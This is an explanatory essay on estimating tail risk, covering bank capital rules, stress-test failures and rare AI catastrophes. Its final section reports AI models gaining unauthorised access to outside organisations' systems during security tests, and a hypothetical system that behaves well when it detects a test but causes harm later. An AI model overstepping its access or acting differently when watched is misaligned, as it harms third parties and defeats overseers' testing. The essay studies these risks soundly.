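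The multiplier on expected shortfall is lower than before, at a minimum of 1.5. Leaving other charges aside, a fully liquid version of the example portfolio would need capital of 1.5 × 7.0%, or about 10.5%, compared with 25% under the 2009 rules. With a 120-day horizon, it would need about 36%. The review lowers capital requirements for liquid positions and raises them for illiquid ones, and the requirement no longer depends much on whether the past year was calm.

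### Estimation error and backtesting

Expected shortfall depends on the sizes of the largest losses, which are hard to estimate. A standard large-sample formula gives the following errors, as a share of the true value, for historical estimates from 250 independent days.

| Distribution | 97.5% VaR | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| t, tail index 3 | 16% | 23% | 29% |

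At the same confidence level, fat tails make expected shortfall much less precise than VaR. But the Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5%, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns, where the gap in precision is modest.

A related complaint is that one extreme observation can change the estimate greatly. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019), a paper on measuring the risk of whole financial systems, calls expected shortfall "coherent—thus non-robust". In a 250-day window, a loss mistyped as 40% would raise the expected shortfall by about six percentage points, while the 99% VaR would move only to the next-larger loss in the ranking. If the 40% loss is real, however, a risk manager should prefer the measure that changes more.

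The argument over backtesting was more technical. To compare forecasters, a statistician looks for a score that is lowest on average for whoever states the true value. A quantity for which such a score exists is called elicitable. VaR is, and *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives the score as

S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y).

Here x is the stated VaR, y is the loss, and 1{x ≥ y} equals one if the loss is no larger than the VaR and zero otherwise. At the 99% level, a loss $1 million above the stated VaR carries a penalty of 0.99 points, and a loss $1 million below it carries a penalty of 0.01.

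The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no score of this kind exists for expected shortfall. An example shows why, taking expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst half of cases. Position A always loses $1 million. Position B has a 25% chance of losing $2 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of $1 million. If a valid score existed, a forecast of $1 million would minimise it under A and under B, and so also if a coin toss decided which position the bank held. But the average loss in the worst half of the combined outcomes is $1.25 million.

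Some critics concluded that expected shortfall couldn't be backtested. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that a score is needed only to rank rival models, whereas a supervisor wants to know whether one bank's figures are right. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree that elicitability, the existence of such a score, is irrelevant to that check. Gneiting's agreement is notable because his proof had started the dispute. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that variance isn't elicitable either, and banks have used it for decades.

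One of Acerbi and Székely's tests divides each loss that exceeds VaR by the expected shortfall stated for that day, then adds up the results. At the 97.5% level, the total over 250 days should average 6.25 for an accurate model and, if returns are normal, exceed about 10.6 in only about 5% of years. If a model understates sigma by a fifth, roughly the error that turns a 99% VaR into a 97% one, the total would exceed that limit nearly nine times in ten. The Committee's count of VaR exceptions flags the same model about as often, but it also flags an accurate model 11% of the time.

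Rival models can also be compared. Fissler and colleagues show that forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall can be validly scored together, and they propose a standard test of whether one forecaster's average score is better than another's by more than chance. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses a simpler method, testing VaR at several levels at once. This approximates a test of expected shortfall, which is an average of VaRs.

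The FRTB avoids the dispute by keeping VaR for backtests. Backtests would have needed a measure other than the capital figure in any case, because an expected shortfall based on 2008 is meant to be far too high for a quiet year, and a bank with a bad model could pass a test against it for years.

### Is a stress period only a longer memory?

A bank could also include a past crisis by lengthening its window, but the calm years would dilute most of its effect. Suppose 20 years of data contain 19 years with a volatility of 0.6% and one with 3%. With equal weights, overall volatility is 0.89% and the 99% VaR under a normal distribution is 2.1%. Historical simulation on the same data gives about 2.5%. Calibrating on the turbulent year alone gives 7.0%. Using a stress period avoids this dilution, and the crisis does not drop out of the data after a year or two.

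Calibrating to a period of stress also removes an incentive to take larger positions when markets are calm. When volatility halved, the invented bank could hold twice as many shares and bonds for the same capital. If the capital charge uses volatilities from 2008, doubling the portfolio doubles the charge however calm the market is. This may be the most valuable part of the reform, and it would work even if the next crisis looked nothing like 2008. But it applies only to regulatory capital, so traders still have the incentive if their bank sets their limits using VaR calculated from recent data.

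The stressed figure still forecasts losses from past events. If banks had calibrated to stress in 2006, they would probably have chosen 1998 or the fall in share prices after 2000, and neither included a national fall in American house prices. Past crises were just as poor a guide for quantitative share funds in 2007 and for holders of shares and bonds in 2022. Using the worst year for the bank's own portfolio helps only if the data contain a suitable year. The required search goes back only to 2007, which leaves out the inflation of the 1970s and the crash of 1987.

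A shared stress period may also lead banks to crowd into a new set of assets. If most banks calibrate to 2008, the assets that did well that year will require little capital at all of them, and 2008 prices don't show what would happen if those banks all had to sell these assets at once.

### Adoption at the end of 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 4.6.2026 amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) recounts repeated delays to the FRTB. Members of the Basel Committee agreed to apply it from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan had put it into force by mid-2024. The EU postponed it twice, to January 2027, mainly to wait for the United States, and then had no legal power to postpone it again.

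In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief, to the end of 2029. Banks would need fewer price observations for each risk factor. They would still run the test that compares each trading desk's profits with those its model produces, but a failure would no longer affect their capital. A bank whose requirement would rise under the FRTB could also offset the increase with its own multiplier, recalculated every three months from the rules it uses now. The new measure therefore need not raise capital requirements before 2030.

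The European Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object to the Commission's act, according to *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. In August they were still examining it, according to a note from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026). The Commission is also working on permanent changes. It will probably drop a discount on the standardised approach, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026), while dealers are asking for more credit for diversification across asset classes.

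According to the Commission, Britain is due to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and the internal-models approach from 2028. The standardised approach is a formula with risk weights set by regulators.

American regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 and allowed 90 days for comments. It departs from the Basel text in places and sets no date for its first application. It would cut the largest Wall Street banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). That figure also covers lending and other risks, so it does not show the effect on modelled trading positions alone. The 2023 version would have raised requirements by 16% and a 2024 revision by 9%, although EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) notes that these two estimates cover different groups of banks.

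The rules were still pending in mid-November, when the Federal Reserve asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over them as premature (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly. Portfolio.hu reports that she expected this before the end of the year, while EconoTimes found no specific date.

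Market-risk experts think small differences in the American text add up to a stronger incentive to use internal models than the British rules provide (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*). Elsewhere the incentive has been weak, and the Commission describes worldwide adoption of these models as very limited. It partly blames this for the shortage of commercial price data that would let more risk factors qualify. Risk managers expect reforms along American lines to bring only a few trading desks back to internal models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which already operate under the FRTB, chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

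## Stress tests and their own dependence on calm data

Calibrating a capital model to data from 2008 prepares a bank for a similar crisis. A stress test can also cover events that have never happened, because it calculates losses under a specified severe scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is. But calculating those losses still requires a model, which modellers usually estimate from past data.

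### From a scenario to a capital shortfall

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) divides every stress test into four elements: the holdings under test, the scenario, the model that translates the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome, usually the remaining capital.

The invented bank has $60 million of shares, $40 million of government bonds and $20 million of capital. Its supervisor chooses a deep recession as the scenario. A model translates the recession into a 30% fall in share prices and a 5% rise in bond prices. The bank loses $18 million on the shares and gains $2 million on the bonds, so its capital falls to $4 million and its assets to $84 million. If the supervisor wants capital of at least 10% of assets after the recession, the bank is $4.4 million short. It can raise that amount from shareholders and use it to repay debt, or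 cut its positions now.

Loans have no daily market price, so the modeller estimates how many borrowers would default at the scenario's levels of unemployment and house prices, and how much the bank would lose on each. If 8% of borrowers default on $50 million of mortgages and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, it loses $1.6 million. The supervisor can choose any unemployment rate, but the 8% default rate comes from a model of how borrowers behaved in the past.

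In a reverse stress test, the modeller assumes that the bank has failed and works out what could have caused it. The invented bank fails when it loses $20 million, so the modeller looks for falls in shares (s) and bonds (b) that satisfy 60s + 40b = 20.

| Bonds | Fall in shares that uses up the capital |
|---|---|
| Gain 10% | 40% |
| Unchanged | 33% |
| Lose 13% | 25% |

A manager who had assumed that bonds always rise when shares fall would see from the last row that both can fall together. In 2022, shares fell 18% and bonds fell 13%, which would have cost this bank $16 million, as much as the recession scenario.

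A reverse stress test makes a bank less likely to overlook a scenario that would ruin it just because nobody thought of it. But a bank with hundreds of risk factors can fail in very many ways, and someone has to decide which ones to examine. Borio and his colleagues observe that people often judge a scenario's plausibility by historical experience, even when they have deliberately invented the scenario.

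### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know how much the largest American banks would lose on mortgages, and many assumed the worst. In February the Treasury announced the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, a stress test of the 19 largest banking organisations. In its adverse scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and 7% in 2010.

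Regulators published the results for each bank in May and projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. Projected loan losses were 9.1% of all loans, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including the Depression. Ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised the money from private sources within the six-month deadline, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more government money.

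Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became a Federal Reserve governor, attributes much of the test's success to the government backstop. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately. Without that promise, announcing that a bank was short of capital could have started a run on it, so regulators would have had a strong reason to find only small shortfalls. The promise allowed them to publish large shortfalls. Investors also had reason to trust the figures because regulators had checked them against each bank's own data.

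Bank shares recovered after the results, and the cost of insuring the large banks' debt returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. The test probably helped, but share prices had been rising since March, and the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer were also supporting the banks in other ways. The scenario was also an inaccurate forecast, since unemployment in 2009 was slightly higher than the regulators had assumed and house prices fell much less.

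Borio and his colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements think stress tests work much better during a crisis than before one. In 2009 regulators knew the danger was in housing, so they could choose a suitable scenario, and recent data were bad enough to make severe losses believable.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before the crisis, the United States tied the capital requirements of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to a stress test. These two government-sponsored companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages by mid-2008. A 1992 law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter that the companies could survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When it came into force in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company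 meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

Both companies comfortably passed the stress test for 24 quarters in a row, up to June 2008. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To separate the model's errors from the scenario's, Frame and his colleagues gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates. It still predicted that about 0.5% of borrowers would default within two years, but the actual figure was 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

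One change in borrowers' behaviour shows why. In data from before 2000, a borrower with a loan above 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan below 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data would have halved its errors after 2006. Frame and his colleagues also tried adding credit scores, the borrower's paperwork, local unemployment and local house prices to the model, and the last two helped most.

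The table shows the capital each version of the model would have required under OFHEO's own scenario, as a share of these mortgages. The legal minimum for guarantees was 0.45%.

| Model | Requirement in the third quarter of 2008 | When it first exceeded the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

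The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO took it from house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. Prices rose 2% over the first ten quarters and later fell 11% from their peak, while national prices fell 18% after 2006. Frame and his colleagues criticise the initial rise, since new loans are most likely to default in their first few years. They do not consider the size of the fall a flaw in itself, because a test severe enough to rule out every failure would make lending too expensive.

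With the extra variables and the actual fall in prices, the test would have required 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. Even this improved version showed no problem for most of the earlier boom, because it covered only loans already made.

Suppose a family buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $160,000, and prices then rise by 30%. If prices later fall by 18%, the house is worth $213,200, and the family can sell it and repay the loan. A neighbour who bought a similar house at the peak for $260,000, with a loan of $208,000, would have only $5,200 left after repaying the loan, probably less than the cost of selling. During a boom, the results of a test on existing loans therefore improve each year, while the loans that will cause the losses have not yet been made. More than half of the two companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

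Including future loans would have required guessing how many the companies would make and how risky those loans would be. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, advised against including them because any such guess was speculative. But assuming no new loans was also a guess, and a worse one for two companies that were still growing.

### Tests that gave no warning

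In an assessment of Iceland's banks published on 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund wrote that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Iceland's three largest banks collapsed about seven weeks later. Borio and his colleagues quote the assessment as typical of what authorities and banks around the world had concluded from their tests before the crisis.

Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, ran simple stress tests on the data available before many past banking crises and compared the results with what followed. The great majority of scenarios based on historical data were too mild, unless the economy was already weak when the crisis began. The growth patterns in their models also did not match many of the crises. A supervisor who bases a stress test on the worst recession on record can therefore still choose a scenario that is too mild, especially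 in good times.

Many tests also stop after calculating each bank's first losses. They leave out what happens when banks sell assets, stop lending to one another or cut credit to the economy, which caused much of the damage in 1987, 1998 and 2007. The Bank of England built one of the most ambitious models of these effects, but it had too little data to estimate how banks lose access to borrowed money, so it used rules of thumb based on past crises.

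The Federal Reserve has since tried to correct for good times by making the severe scenario in its yearly test harsher when the economy is strong. Barr explains that unemployment in this scenario must reach at least 10%, so it has to rise by at least 6 percentage points if the current rate is 4%, but by at least 3 if the rate is 7%. A harsher scenario still cannot correct a default model estimated from borrowers who have never faced such a rise in unemployment.

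### Passing the wrong test

Even a severe stress test can miss losses from risks that its scenario leaves out. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks, and both Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The test had assumed losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they planned to keep until maturity, which made up most of their government bond holdings.

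The European Banking Authority ran a tougher test in July 2011. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with core capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets, about twice the pass mark. By October it could no longer borrow enough to stay in business, and the French and Belgian governments had to intervene. The test measured capital, while Dexia's most urgent problem was its dependence on short-term loans from lenders worried about its government bonds.

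Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 because rising interest rates reduced the value of long-dated bonds it had bought when rates were low. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its total capital was about $16 billion. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

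The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 was a recession with short-term rates near zero and falling long-term yields, which would have raised the value of Silicon Valley Bank's long-term bonds. The bank was not due to join the test until 2024, but taking it earlier would not have exposed the danger that rising rates posed to those bonds. The scenario was a reasonable reading of recent history, since the Federal Reserve had cut rates in every American recession of the previous three decades, but it did not test how banks would fare if inflation pushed rates up.

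The bank's own models showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. In April 2022, managers changed the models to assume that depositors would keep their money at the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk. A reverse stress test would have led them to the more useful question of what could force the bank to sell all its bonds, since doing so would use up nearly all its capital. The obvious answer was a large withdrawal of deposits, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully.

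The Federal Reserve has since tried extra scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one that combines recession with inflation. Testing several scenarios is better than testing one, but supervisors still have to think of the right ones.

### The Federal Reserve's changes of September 2026

Since 2020 the yearly test has directly set part of each large American bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. Banks complained that the buffer changed unpredictably and that they could not examine the models behind it, and their trade groups sued in December 2024.

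On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted two rules in response. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6 to 1. Under the first rule, the Federal Reserve publishes its models and asks for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks instead of one and count the larger loss, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Under the second rule, starting in 2028, it will average each bank's two latest results once both come from models the public has had a chance to review.

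The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly movement in capital requirements without materially changing their total. Averaging two years' results would typically halve the movement if results in different years were independent and equally variable. The change in the average is half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, and under those assumptions that difference is typically as large as the one between consecutive years. But averaging also delays the response to bad news. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 3 percentage points to 5 and stays there, the buffer, ignoring dividends, rises to 4 in the first year and 5 in the second.

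According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that openness would make the test more sensitive to the risks banks actually take. The banks' trade groups said public comment would make the test more accurate and help them plan their capital. Both arguments have some merit, since outsiders can find mistakes in a model only if they can see it.

Barr cast the only vote against the plan. He had opposed it when the Federal Reserve proposed it, warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) of "an ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". His main precedent is OFHEO, which by law had to publish its whole model and every coefficient. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, had stressed in an earlier version of their study that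 the failed test was fully disclosed. They suggest that the burden of publishing each change may explain why OFHEO never updated the model, but do not prove it. The Federal Reserve can still revise its models if it asks for comment on important changes.

That process has already caused one delay. Retail Banker International reports that in February 2026 the Federal Reserve set the scenarios for that year's test of 32 banks but kept their existing capital buffers until 2027, so that it could first consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze requirements at outdated levels when new results would soon be available. The one-year freeze is the same kind of problem as OFHEO's seven years without an update, though much less serious.

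Barr also expects banks to exploit what they learn. In the late 2010s some bought cheap short-term hedges that paid out in a recession like the one in the scenario. The hedges reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, but would have been too expensive to renew as a real recession approached. A bank that can see the full model can also move into assets whose risk the model understates, as LTCM's optimiser did by accident. If many banks do this, they will crowd into the same assets. Public comment may not correct these errors, because a bank has reason to object only when the model overstates its losses.

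These objections are convincing for a test that sets capital requirements. Barr would instead set buffers by a fixed regulation and use the tests to look for weaknesses under many scenarios. He concedes that fixed buffers would fit each bank's risks less closely. The trade groups told a court on 3 December that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

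### New guidance on model risk

American regulators also changed their advice on how banks should check their models. Since April 2011 they had advised banks, in a letter known as SR 11-7, to have models reviewed by people who did not build them and to compare predictions with outcomes. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced that letter with SR 26-2, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as tailored to each bank's size, complexity and use of models, and as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets.

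The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. This gives banks more freedom to concentrate on the models that matter most, but it makes it harder for a risk manager to justify spending money to check a model that seems to be working. OFHEO's prediction errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006, so comparing predictions with outcomes would have given little reason for alarm until house prices began to fall. To find the problem earlier, somebody would have had to question the age of the data while the results still looked acceptable.

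The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for public input on the excluded systems.

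## Estimating catastrophic AI failures from a quiet record

OFHEO's default model seemed to work until house prices fell. People sometimes judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by a similar record, reasoning that it must be small because AI systems have caused none so far. A catastrophe here means an event that kills thousands of people or does comparable damage.

### What a year without a catastrophe rules out

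If catastrophes happen independently and at a constant rate, then by the rule of three, a year without one gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 catastrophes a year. Hardly anyone expects that many, so the limit rules out almost no serious estimate. If people use AI ten times as much the next year and the risk per use stays the same, the limit for that year rises to about 30.

Earlier quiet years add little when use is growing fast. Suppose use has multiplied by g every year for a long time. Measured in units of the latest year's use, all past use adds up to

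1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … = g/(g − 1).

Next year's use will be g in the same units, so the limit on next year's catastrophes is 3g divided by g/(g − 1), or 3(g − 1). This limit is 27 if use grows tenfold each year, 3 if it doubles and 0.3 if it grows by 10%. A quiet history is therefore much better evidence about an established technology than about one that is spreading quickly.

Counting answers instead of years does not help. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people may query a language model, a program that generates text, billions of times a day. If a model has given a billion answers without a disaster, the chance of disaster per answer is at most about 3 in a billion. At that rate, the next billion answers could still include three disasters, and the limit is the same for any disaster-free record when future use equals past use.

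Bayes' rule gives a similar result. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%. Three quiet years lower the probability of the worse case from 50% to only 42%.

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk therefore come mostly from argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer. The essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction from AI, depending on the wording of the question. Engineers who assess a refinery can usually check such a figure against years of failure data. No such data exist for AI catastrophes, so two people who disagree about the risk will still disagree after several more quiet years.

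### Incidents that nobody had looked for

The rule of three also assumes that someone notices every event. If people notice only a fraction q of them, the limit for one quiet year rises from 3 to 3/q. Noticing only one event in ten raises the limit to 30, as a tenfold rise in use would.

In 2026 three AI developers disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The table gives the dates.

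| Developer | Incidents occurred | Developer discovered them | Developer disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April to July | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | July | 18 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms the date of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI's August technical report covers the earlier dates. Hugging Face, the affected company, announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

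Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only after OpenAI's announcement. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents a day later. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the review covered more than 141,000 test runs and the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. The victims were not a reliable source of warnings either, since two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

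Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). Until then, Google had been one of the few AI developers with no disclosed security lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). For most of that summer, Google's public record looked better than OpenAI's, although Google's incidents had happened first.

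Databases of AI incidents depend on these disclosures. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database with an AI-written summary, is dated 1 September but describes events from April to July. A researcher who counted incidents by entry date would assign these events to September, making the spring look quieter than it was.

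None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and an event that killed thousands of people would hardly go unnoticed for months. The delays therefore do little to weaken the claim that no AI catastrophe has happened. They matter more for estimating large failures from small ones, as extreme value theory does with market losses. The fitted tail will be too fat if small incidents go missing more often than large ones and too thin if companies keep their worst incidents secret, and nobody knows which error is larger.

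The MIRI essay also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which the driver discovers only when he needs it. Safeguards against rare disasters mostly fail in the hidden way. The engineer adds that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to conceal deception better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. This is one author's opinion, but if it is right, fixing visible problems could make the record less informative.

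### Financial mechanisms and their AI counterparts

An AI record that comes mostly from older models resembles a calm calibration window. Developers replace their models within months, and a model that cannot carry out a harmful task will have a clean record whatever its other faults. It is less clear whether risk rises or falls as models change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* credits better training with making harmful outputs much less likely. A new model could therefore fail less often than its predecessor but do more damage when it fails, and the predecessor's record cannot show which effect matters more.

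The case that harm from AI is fat-tailed rests on analogy. Taleb could estimate tail indices from decades of daily prices, but AI has no comparable series of losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that data on rare and costly events are scarce even in computer security, where attacks are common, partly because many organisations do not publish their breaches. It is reasonable to suspect that AI losses have a fat tail, because software can act in many places at once. But nobody can yet say whether the tail index is 1 or 4, and the difference would greatly change any estimate of extreme losses.

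There is better support for the idea that AI systems can fail together. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. An input that reliably makes one copy fail should do the same to the others, unless their operators have added different safeguards. A thousand copies are therefore more like a thousand mortgages in one town than a thousand independent loans. Different developers can also share a weakness. The Brussels Times reports that the same testing company, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and in similar ones at Meta. The incidents may therefore partly result from one flaw in how the tests were set up, and counting them as independent failures would exaggerate the evidence about the models.

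In finance, calm periods encouraged borrowing. A company might similarly remove human checks on an AI system because the system has made no serious mistakes. This sounds plausible, but a researcher would have to show that companies with fewer recorded failures dropped more safeguards. Growing use of AI is not evidence of this, since companies may find the systems useful or cheap.

AI may also have a problem that market data do not. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test and causes harm later. The system's test record would be as misleading as the Swiss franc's calm exchange rate before January 2015. The center presents this as a possibility to guard against, not as something it has observed.

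### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to try to predict failures after release from these smaller tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The paper calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A test can measure this probability even if no sampled answer is harmful, because the model computes a probability for each possible word.

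The next step is to estimate how the worst query's elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Equivalently, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

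In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability, p, of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 probability. −ln p therefore falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The last three rows of the table extend that pattern.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
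| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and took one answer to each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a million queries would include some that produce the harmful answer fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. But across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a rival method that fitted one curve to all the queries, much as a simple VaR model fits one curve to all returns.

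Jones and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the rival method. Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how a model would act with real tools, as the researchers accept.

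These are good results for an extrapolation, and estimates of AI risk usually lack this kind of check. But the largest gap between test and forecast was three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a gap of six. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is the assumption behind every calibration window. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on queries whose distribution had changed, and they note that attackers adapt and that users find new purposes for a model.

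*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. A researcher samples from an altered, unsafe version of the model that gives such answers more often. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the altered version once in ten. Getting about ten harmful answers would take ten million tries with the original but only a hundred with the altered version. To correct for the alteration, the researcher weights each answer by how likely the original was to produce it, relative to the altered version. The method can still miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered version rarely gives.

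### Estimating a failure without finding an example

ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, passes its input through successive layers of calculations. ARC proposes to follow an approximate distribution of all inputs through these layers, instead of one input at a time. If the last layers detect catastrophic actions, the final distribution gives their probability.

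ARC illustrates the idea with a detector that responds only when an action is extreme in 20 ways at once. If each condition has a probability of 1 in 100 and they are independent, the combined probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If one common cause produced all 20, the probability would be 1 in 100. The history of mortgage securities is a reason to be cautious about assuming independence. ARC hopes to describe networks in terms of features that are close to independent, so the approach depends on finding such features.

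ARC acknowledged in the proposal that its experiments had not yet done better than importance sampling, and that it did not know how to build a catastrophe detector with the properties it needed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small language models to compare importance sampling with fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extending it. Importance sampling again did better, although both methods did better than ordinary sampling.

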